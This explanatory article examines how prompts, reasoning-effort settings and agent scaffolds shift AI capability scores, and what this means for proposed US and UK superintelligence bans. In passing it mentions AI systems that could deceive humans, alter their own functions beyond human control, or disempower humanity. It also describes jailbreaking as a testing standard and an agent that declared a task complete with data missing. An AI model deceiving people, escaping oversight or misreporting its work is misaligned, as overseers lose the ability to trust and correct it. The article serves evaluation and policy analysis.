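# How prompts and agent scaffolds change an AI model's measured capability, and what a legal ceiling must fix

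## What a capability score measures and what a legal ceiling would do with it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. How the tester runs the model can change the score a lot. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with two different sets of supporting software. The same trained network scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

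A gap of that size is a nuisance for someone comparing products. It becomes a legal problem if a statute forbids AI above some level of capability, because the same network may then be legal under one test and illegal under another. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed such statutes. Separating the things that a score combines helps show what their proposals would need.

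The **model** is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, which takes in text and produces more text. It stays the same as long as its weights do. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or keep notes from one day to the next. The **scaffold**, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that handles such things. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and determines when to retry or stop. **Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, scaffolding, repeated attempts or further training. The **elicitation conditions** of a test are everything about it that can change the score, except the model and the tasks.

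So a score has two arguments. Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation conditions e, with the tasks held constant. There is no plain S(m). A table that lists one number per model has either used the same e for every row or mixed the effects of models and conditions. Suppose an old model m₁ scored 40% under old conditions e₁, and a new model m₂ scores 65% under new conditions e₂. The gain splits like this:

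S(m₂, e₂) − S(m₁, e₁) = [S(m₂, e₁) − S(m₁, e₁)] + [S(m₂, e₂) − S(m₂, e₁)]

If the new model scores 50% under the old conditions, then 10 of the 25 points came with the new model and 15 with the new conditions. This split is a little arbitrary. Running the old model under the new conditions instead might give different shares, since a scaffold that helps a strong model may not help a weak one.

### One task, step by step

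Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can repair a fault in a computer program that it has not seen before. (The task and its numbers are invented, but the procedure is typical.)

The tester starts with a prompt. It might be one line, such as "fix the failing date function", or it might also advise the model to reproduce the fault first, change as little as possible, and check the repair before submitting. The tester then gives the model tools. A model that can only read files has to infer from the code whether a repair works, but one that can also run the program can test it.

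The scaffold joins these into a loop. It sends the model the instructions, a description of the tools and perhaps a list of files. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and sends back the output, and this repeats for perhaps fifty rounds. Much depends on routine details, such as how the scaffold handles very long program output. A model can take in only so much text at once, so at some point the scaffold has to cut or summarise what came before. If it cuts the error message from round three, the model may spend rounds twenty to thirty looking for it again.

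A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write during the task (a token is a word or a piece of one). A run that would have found the repair in round 45 counts as a failure if the budget runs out in round 40. Finally, the tester chooses how many attempts to allow. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That figure is meaningful in practice only if someone can tell a good repair from the bad ones.

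The variable e includes the prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts, token budget, and some smaller settings, none of which changes the model's weights. Scores also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs and because any test is a sample of the tasks one might have set. On a test of 100 tasks, the score of a model whose true success rate is 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. More tasks and more runs reduce that error, but they don't correct for a badly chosen e, which shifts the true rate itself.

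### The American proposals

A **capability ceiling** is a legal rule that prohibits AI systems whose capability exceeds a stated level. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill that would set one, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the prohibited systems in two ways. The first definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" mental abilities equal to or above those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

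The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" extend the definition beyond what a system does as it stands to what other people could get it to do with little trouble. Whether a new scaffold around an unchanged model counts as a modification is open to argument.

It is unclear whether the bills introduced in Congress kept the phrase. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both went to committee and neither had become law by early November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors' release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy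 or disempower humanity. This description has "exceeds" where the earlier summary had "match or exceed" and "most" where it had "a broad range", and it omits the words about easy modification.

The release's wording appears to make the ban narrower, because the summary's wording would cover a system that equals people at many tasks but fewer than half, and the release's would not. But a press release is a poor guide to statutory language, and this one seems to shorten the bill. The Associated Press received the bill before its publication, and its account, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, includes the words "plan and execute", which are in the September summary but not in the release. The release may have dropped the missing phrase too, although the AP account also lacks it, which is some evidence that the phrase isn't in the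 bill. Only the text of S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 can settle the point, and anyone drafting a test for the ban should start there.

The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These are also capabilities that a tester would have to elicit.

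The full text of an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, has the "easily modified" language. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025, in the AGORA archive of AI laws). It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics together. The AI can enable a device or software to work autonomously for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives; to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks; and to "potentially exhibit" a capacity to alter its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

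The repeated words "enable a device or software" separate the AI from the thing that acts, much as an engineer separates a model from its scaffold, and they make the AI responsible for what the two do together. But the bill defines an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool", and a lawyer could probably argue that this means the model, the scaffold or both together.

S. 2938 would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, forbid developers to deploy advanced AI without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge how close AI systems were to superintelligence and draw up options for preventing it, but the bill itself would not ban superintelligence. A later law setting a ceiling could reuse the bill's testing programme and its definition of superintelligence.

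### The British proposal

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill instead defines the systems it would forbid by the harm they can do, without comparing them with human intelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. As quoted by Mondaq (2026), its definition covers an "AI system which can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through an ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned in their work. The bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building such a system.

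The bill's prospects are poor. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister in support, but the government declined to back it, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The Commons had scheduled its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. That debate probably did not happen, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described the first such debate as upcoming. A local paper's headline is thin evidence, but it fits the forecast in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* that the bill would not get much further without government support. By the start of December, the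 Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was seeking international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which did not include a statutory ban.

### What the definitions leave to the tester

Someone has to apply each of these definitions. For the American wording, that means choosing the tasks that stand for "a broad range" or "most domains", measuring how well humans do on them, and running the AI on them. Human scores also depend on the test conditions. A chemist will score higher with a library and a week than with a pencil and an hour, so a law that compares AI with people has to specify which conditions apply.

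The British wording avoids the human baseline but raises a harder question about how to test a system. No regulator can wait to see whether a system damages national security, so a tester would need a substitute, perhaps a simulated government network with people defending it. The result would then depend on how good the defenders were and on the access and tools the tester gave the system. For example, a model with no network connection could not neutralise anyone. The phrase "can cause" therefore needs an e as much as "matches or exceeds" does.

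The published accounts of the two bans do not specify e. Neither the sponsors' summary of the American bill nor the British definition gives a prompt, tool set, scaffold, number of attempts or token budget. This need not be a drafting fault. Sanders and Casar would set up a federal agency with "model review processes". Someone would still have to write the test conditions, but they could go into the agency's rules, which officials can revise more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

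S. 2938 sets some of the conditions for eliciting a model's capabilities. Its testing programme must use protocols that "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques", with testers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The requirement therefore sets a standard, based on what outsiders could do, for only one part of elicitation, overcoming refusals. A model that refuses nothing may still fail a task because it lacks a tool. Developers would also have to hand over weights, code and the "interface engine or other implementation" on request, which would give testers much of what they need to build a strong scaffold. However, the bill doesn't require testers to build one, and it doesn't set the number of attempts or the size of the budget to allow.

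Both American bills do contain one measure that needs no elicitation conditions, the amount of computation used in training. According to The Standard, the pause on advanced AI in the Sanders-Casar House bill would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. S. 2938 covers systems above 10²⁶. A developer can count those operations once, and no later prompt will change the count. But the count doesn't measure what a model can do, which is what a ban on superintelligence concerns.

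### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the ceiling is a score of c = 60% on some official test (the figures are again invented). The regulator tests a new model with a simple scaffold, records 48%, and permits it. Three months after release, an outside team writes a scaffold with better memory management and a tool for checking work, and the same model scores 71%. The regulator has permitted a model that others could raise above the ceiling. In symbols, S(m, e) ≤ c for the e of the official test, but S(m, e′) > c for some e′ within other people's reach. This is the danger of **under-elicitation**, which means testing a model so weakly that its score falls well below what others could get from it. It is especially serious if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can then recall every copy.

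The opposite mistake is to ban a model for capability that comes from its scaffold. Suppose the regulator, to avoid under-elicitation, hires programmers to build a scaffold for the official test, with detailed procedures for each type of task, and the new model scores 66%. Before banning it, the regulator should test an old, legal model in the same scaffold. If that model scores 63%, most of the credit belongs to the programmers, and banning the new model would reduce danger very little.

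One objection is that the public faces whole systems, and a dangerous combination of model and scaffold is dangerous whichever part contributed more. That is a good reason to prohibit the combination, but a much weaker reason to prohibit the model if models already on sale would do nearly as well with the same scaffold. If the scaffold contains only ordinary equipment, such as a file editor and somewhere to keep notes, the skill lies in using the equipment. The old model would presumably score far lower with that scaffold, so it is fair to count the result against the new one.

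Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the American bill prohibits too much, because AI already in use has, on the sponsors' own account, the traits that the bill would ban. The complaint has some force, since "a broad range of domains or tasks", the wording in the September summary, is not a high bar. Whether a particular system clears it depends on the tasks, human baselines and elicitation conditions, so the definition alone cannot settle the question. For violations, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, a "corporate death penalty" for companies and supervised destruction of the forbidden systems.

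A regulator cannot avoid both errors by testing harder. Stronger elicitation tends to raise every model's score, so if c stays the same, the test catches more of the models that outsiders could push over the line, but also more of those that owe their score to the scaffold. Raising c to compensate brings back the risk of permitting too much. The 60% figure has no fixed meaning until someone specifies e, so a legislature that enacts only the number lets whoever runs the test decide which models are legal.

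## Fixing the prompt and the reasoning instructions

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change, and testers rarely write it the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, compared the templates that four public testing programs use for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. One template ends with "Let's think step by step". The second also includes an instruction to think step by step, and specifies the exact form of the last line, the word "Answer" followed by a letter. The third specifies the same last line but omits the instruction to think, and the fourth calls for only the letter.

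Besides the wording, a tester chooses the answer format and whether to put worked examples before the question (a "few-shot" prompt has some, a "zero-shot" prompt has none). After the model responds, a program or a second model finds the answer in the text and compares it with the key. This step, called answer extraction, depends on the answer format the prompt requests. A program that searches for "Answer: C" will mark "the third option is right" as wrong, even if C is correct.

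### Why written steps help

A **chain of thought** is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate its effect with a question that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The prompt first gives a solved problem about tennis balls. When that solution reads only "The answer is 11", the model answers the apple question with 27. When the solution shows its working (two cans of three balls make six, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model also writes out its steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gets the right answer.

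A model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each. To answer 9 at once, it has to do both sums within the calculation for a single token. If it writes down the 3 first, it can read the 3 back and has only one sum left. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending the model's computation beyond its layers, the fixed series of stages that each token passes through.

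To gain from a chain of thought, the model has to write actual intermediate results before its answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. It solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary examples and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It solved only 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the reasoning came after the answer, it solved 6.1%.

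Eight worked examples with reasoning greatly improved larger models' scores on GSM8K, raising Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% and OpenAI's largest GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. On single-step problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the reasoning. Small models often got worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Scores also depended on the choice of examples. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's.

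*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

Their results were also an early sign that the phrase used to extract an answer can change the measured score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score without reasoning was 12.7% with one extraction phrase and 54.3% with another. Step-by-step reasoning therefore appeared to raise the score by 42 points with the first phrase and lower it by 2 with the second. Guessing would score about 50% on such questions, so the 12.7% reflects the phrase more than the model's ability.

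### What the instruction adds now

Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so an instruction to reason has less effect. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction on three small models from 2024. Their results can be compared with the 2022 result because both used the same test and the same phrase.

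| Model, tested on GSM8K | Without the phrase | With "Let's think step by step" | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (Kojima and colleagues) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Pushkin and colleagues) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Pushkin and colleagues) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 |
| Mathstral-7B (Pushkin and colleagues) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 |

Some of the decline comes from the baseline. Kojima and colleagues' comparison prompt pushed the model to answer at once, whereas Pushkin and colleagues gave only the problem and let the model reply freely. Given only the problem, Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, already wrote out the steps. Llama sometimes did not work through them before answering. Asked how much water was in a mixture of drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct answer, 15, but ended by repeating 16.

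Worked examples tripled PaLM's score in 2022 but lowered Mathstral's. With examples from the test's own training set, Mathstral scored at most 74.2%, nearly ten points below its score with none. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract the model by making it imitate someone else's style and layout. A tester who uses the standard few-shot prompt because the literature does may therefore underestimate a newer model's capability.

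In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. Among models with built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, compared with telling them to answer directly, but lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. These models also took 20–80% longer to reply. Models without built-in reasoning gained more, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of that gain exists because many of these models reason without being asked, and telling them to answer directly stops them and lowers the baseline.

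All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but their results still support the modest conclusion that, with a reasoning model, the phrase is almost irrelevant and forbidding reasoning in the prompt is a much bigger danger than failing to ask for it.

### Formatting, and how much of its effect was scoring

Trivial formatting changes can also change a score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only spacing, capitalization, the separators between fields and option numbering. Across 53 tasks, with ten formats sampled for each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

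A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same format did not make the comparison fair. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points, changing the format made it trail by at least two points about 14% of the time.

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by which of the permitted answers they rated most probable, without reading any reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that this rigid scoring creates much of the sensitivity to prompts. They put school science questions to Google's Gemma-2 in 12 differently worded templates. When they scored it by probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read the replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a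 point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This makes it hard to read the 76-point gap as a difference in what LLaMA-2-13B could do, though it does not overturn the 2023 figures, which came from older models and other tasks. Wording still affected which hard questions Gemma-2 got right, even though gains and losses can cancel out in the total score. People who checked its replies to 50 GPQA Diamond questions reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of them, compared with 86% of the school science questions.

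Using a model as the judge adds another prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4.1-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent wordings of the judging instructions on only 7 of 10 questions. But choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking one against a key, and Hua and colleagues got nearly identical scores from two different judges. They also found that a program could check answers in competition mathematics if it recognised equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

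Faulty answer extraction can still make a test score badly wrong. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B one worked example and used a program that looked for four hash signs followed by a number, the layout in the example. The model scored 3.0%. When they instead asked it to restate its final answer as a bare number, it scored 86.9%. With sixteen examples, the score from the program rose to 81.1% because the model had learned to write the hash signs, while the score from restated answers fell slightly to 84.5%.

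Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found the same failure with JSON, a strict layout that programs can read. When told to reply only in JSON, Microsoft's Phi-4 usually began with a formatting mark that the scoring program could not handle. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies and counted 0.7% as correct. Across layouts, Phi-4's accuracy varied by 76 points on average, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72B's varied by 2.4. Mehta cut every reply off after 24 tokens, which probably exaggerates the problem, since a model that starts with formatting has few tokens left for the answer.

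Stronger models' scores generally vary less with the prompt. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, and got between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score in that range has a standard error of about three points, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied as much. But models with similar scores on free-form answers can behave differently under a strict format. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 score 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems, but diverge sharply when the prompt constrains the layout of the answer.

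### The reasoning-effort setting

A setting has mostly replaced the old instruction. Many developers let the user choose a **reasoning effort**, such as low, medium, high or max, which controls how much chain of thought the model produces before it replies or acts. The user may never see that text.

The choice of effort setting can decide whether a model is over a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at max effort but 38.6% at medium, with the same scaffold and puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A higher setting doesn't always produce a higher score, since Astra scored 35.2% with the setting at "none" and 17.5% at low. The medium run also cost more than the max run, at about $48,000 compared with about $26,000.

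In other cases the effort setting hardly matters. With the other scaffold that ARC Prize used, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, which left little room for improvement. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its 2026 models, scores 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and the company's published comparisons imply 51.9 at medium effort. A regulator cannot know in advance whether the setting will matter much, so it has to run the model at more than one level, including the highest available.

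A tester should log how many reasoning tokens each run used as well as the chosen reasoning level, because the level may not determine how long the model reasons. Epoch AI found that one route to gpt-oss, through an intermediary to Amazon's servers, lost the setting, so the model performed identically at low, medium and high. Some models also adjust their own reasoning time. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, gives a single anecdote of this, in which ChatGPT was asked to count references. It reasoned for under five seconds and got the number wrong, then in a new conversation reasoned for about 400 seconds and got it right.

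### What to record, and how to recognise a failed prompt

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, lists as a minimum the exact template, the sampling settings, the order of the questions, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. A ceiling test should add to this list any worked examples, any system message (standing instructions that precede the question), the reasoning effort requested and used, the limit on reply length, the method for extracting the answer and, if a model judges the answers, the judge's prompt.

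The rule for combining scores from different prompts needs particular care, because it can determine whether a model is legal. Suppose the ceiling is 60% and three reasonable prompts give 52%, 58% and 63%. The model is permitted if the rule uses the average, but banned if it uses the maximum. The maximum better fits the purpose of a ceiling, which is to limit what a model can do, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability. If a model's true rate is 58% under each of 12 prompts, and the test has 200 questions with independent errors for each prompt, the highest score will average nearly 64%. In practice, prompts tested on the same questions have correlated errors, so the excess is smaller. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another avoids this bias.

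Of the signs of failure, unparsed answers are the easiest to count. If a is the share of answers scored correct and u is the share the program could not read, the model's accuracy under that prompt lies between a and a + u. For Phi-4 with JSON, this range runs from 0.7% to 97.9%, so the test established almost nothing about its accuracy. A model that scores 48% with 15% unparsed could be as high as 63%, so a regulator shouldn't certify it as below 60% until someone has repaired the extraction. Empty and truncated replies also belong in u. Epoch AI got both from some commercial services, and found that gpt-oss needed a token limit above 32,000 to attempt GPQA Diamond properly, which several services did not allow.

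Refusals also belong in u, because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. But a tester should count them separately, because they need a different fix from a broken layout.

Misread instructions are harder to catch, because the answer may still parse correctly. A model may number its choice when the key uses letters, or solve the worked example again instead of the question. Pushkin and colleagues saw Llama and Qwen finish a correct solution and then continue with an imaginary conversation, so a program that takes the last number in the text could take one from the wrong problem. A score below chance reveals such a fault, but usually someone has to read a sample of the replies, especially those marked wrong. After repairing the prompt, the tester should rerun every question, since rerunning only the failures would give the model a second chance at the questions it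 had missed.

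## Choosing the tools and the scaffold

A test such as GPQA Diamond ends when the model replies. Repairing a program or researching a question on the web can take dozens of steps, and the scaffold determines what the model can see and do at each step. A model working in such a loop is called an **agent**. In published comparisons using the same model, changing the scaffold moved scores by between 0.3 and nearly 48 points. A tester needs to know why that range is so wide and where a given test is likely to fall within it.

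### How each step can lose a task

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides a scaffold into six parts: what the model observes, how its context is managed, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and checks on the work. When the agent runs, these parts form a cycle. The scaffold builds the context, the model calls a tool, the scaffold returns the result, and then either the model or the scaffold retries, continues or stops. Any of these steps can cause the agent to fail a task that the model could have solved.

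Long tasks can produce more text than fits in the context, the text the model can read at one time. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on research questions. Some runs exceeded the 200,000-token limits of two Claude models, so for the reruns he had the scaffold drop the oldest tool results first. That rule can discard a clue the model still needs.

The context can also contain conflicting instructions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found an example in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The test's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway and mark a separate field "false". Some models explained their failure in the answer field, which lowered their scores.

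A model can use only the tools its scaffold offers. The small programming scaffold mini-swe-agent gives the model a command line and kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. If compiling a program takes two minutes, the model has to think of running the job in the background. Mismatched software is harder for the model to notice. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two scaffolds that gave the agent a different copy of Node, which runs JavaScript programs, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, the grader crashed on it, and the run counted as a failure.

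After calling a tool, the model has to read the result, if there is one. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a task with a limited number of queries to a function. Running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, the model several times used most of its queries in a script that never printed the answers. In other cases, the model receives a result and ignores it. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in *BankerToolBench*, a test of junior investment bankers' work, that requested the same company filing more than ten times. The error message suggested a command for listing the available filings, but the agent never tried it and declared the task complete with the data missing. That was mostly the model's failure, but a scaffold that interrupted repeated identical calls might have rescued the run.

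Scaffolds differ most visibly in how runs end. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. In OpenHands-SDK, 14 of the 54 failures were plausible but wrong solutions that the agent had accepted, and another 12 hit the limit of 40 turns. Goose and OpenCode had no failures from accepting a plausible but wrong solution. OpenCode, which had no turn limit, ran out of time in 15 of its 53 failures. METR also saw OpenAI's GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, end many runs with a report to the user that offered to do more if asked. Codex normally has a user who can accept such an offer, but METR's runs had none.

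These problems are common. Kapoor and colleagues had language models search the logs of 1,634 runs on three tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed without the obstacle, so 40% is not the share of failures that the scaffold or test caused. Agents that recovered from an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed, although recovery may be easier on easier tasks.

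A scaffold can also do the work that the test is supposed to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, and a script with no model in it scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left the scaffold's jobs to the model and checked the records against the truth, eight models scored between zero and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Under the original set-up, any ceiling below 96 would have banned all the models and the script.

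### Adding and removing tools

The list of tools is the easiest part of a scaffold to vary. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real changes to open-source programs. On that leaderboard, adding one tool, a helper agent that searches the code, raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points with everything else the same. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

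More tools can also make an agent worse. The same paper reports that the software company Vercel cut an agent from 15 tools to two, and that the agent's success rate then rose from 80% to 100%. Without the number of tasks, this evidence is only anecdotal, but the effect is plausible because each tool takes up room in the context and gives the model another chance to choose wrongly.

A model with a command line can write its own substitute for many missing tools, including a code search, which may be why the helper added so little. But it cannot create a network connection or a database subscription, so tool access should matter most when a task depends on something outside the agent's machine. A tester who withholds that access may record a score of zero caused by the missing tool rather than by the model.

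### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Starace's trial is the most careful of those that found large effects. He published his hypotheses and methods before collecting data. He used GAIA, a test of general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He ran 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. He tested Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

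He ran each model in three scaffolds. ReAct is the standard simple loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model plays three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then starts afresh to carry it out.

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. This 28-point gap is the largest of ten such gaps. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the harder questions and 4 on the easier ones. In the three-role scaffold, 18% of Opus's runs on the harder questions did not finish, mostly because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own published software could not read, which crashed the run. The 28-point gap excludes the crashed runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points.

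The larger figure is right only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful because the error occurred when the agent fetched web pages, so the crashes may have mostly affected questions that needed a lot of fetching. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

Starace acknowledges that the scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two scaffolds that shared a set of tools, and much better in both than in ReAct, so the tools may account for a good part of the gap. For Haiku 4.5, however, the order of work clearly mattered. It scored 22.6% on the easier questions when it had to plan everything first, roughly half its score in its best scaffold. It also did clearly better in the three-role scaffold, which had the same tools as the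 plan-first one.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is broader, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds designed for a particular test with a general one of their own. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults. Some of the gaps were large. According to Zhang and colleagues, who take the figures from the leaderboard, switching to the general scaffold on the programming test cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini by nearly 48 points.

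Epoch AI found smaller but substantial differences on SWE-benchVerified. Switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch AI concluded that the scaffold affects scores on such tests more than any other part of the set-up, especially for weaker models.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard scaffold used for all models, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in SEAL were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues infer from these results that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice of model.

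### Where it made little difference

Dan and colleagues tested that idea by running each of three open-weight models in each of three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of their revised SWE-Bench Pro. The scaffolds were mini-swe-agent, which has a single tool, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't limit the length of a command.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap in points, all 642 tasks | Gap in points, 51 hard tasks |
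|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 21.6 |

(The gaps were calculated from unrounded scores.) For two of the three models, the choice of scaffold hardly mattered. Across all runs, the task explained 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

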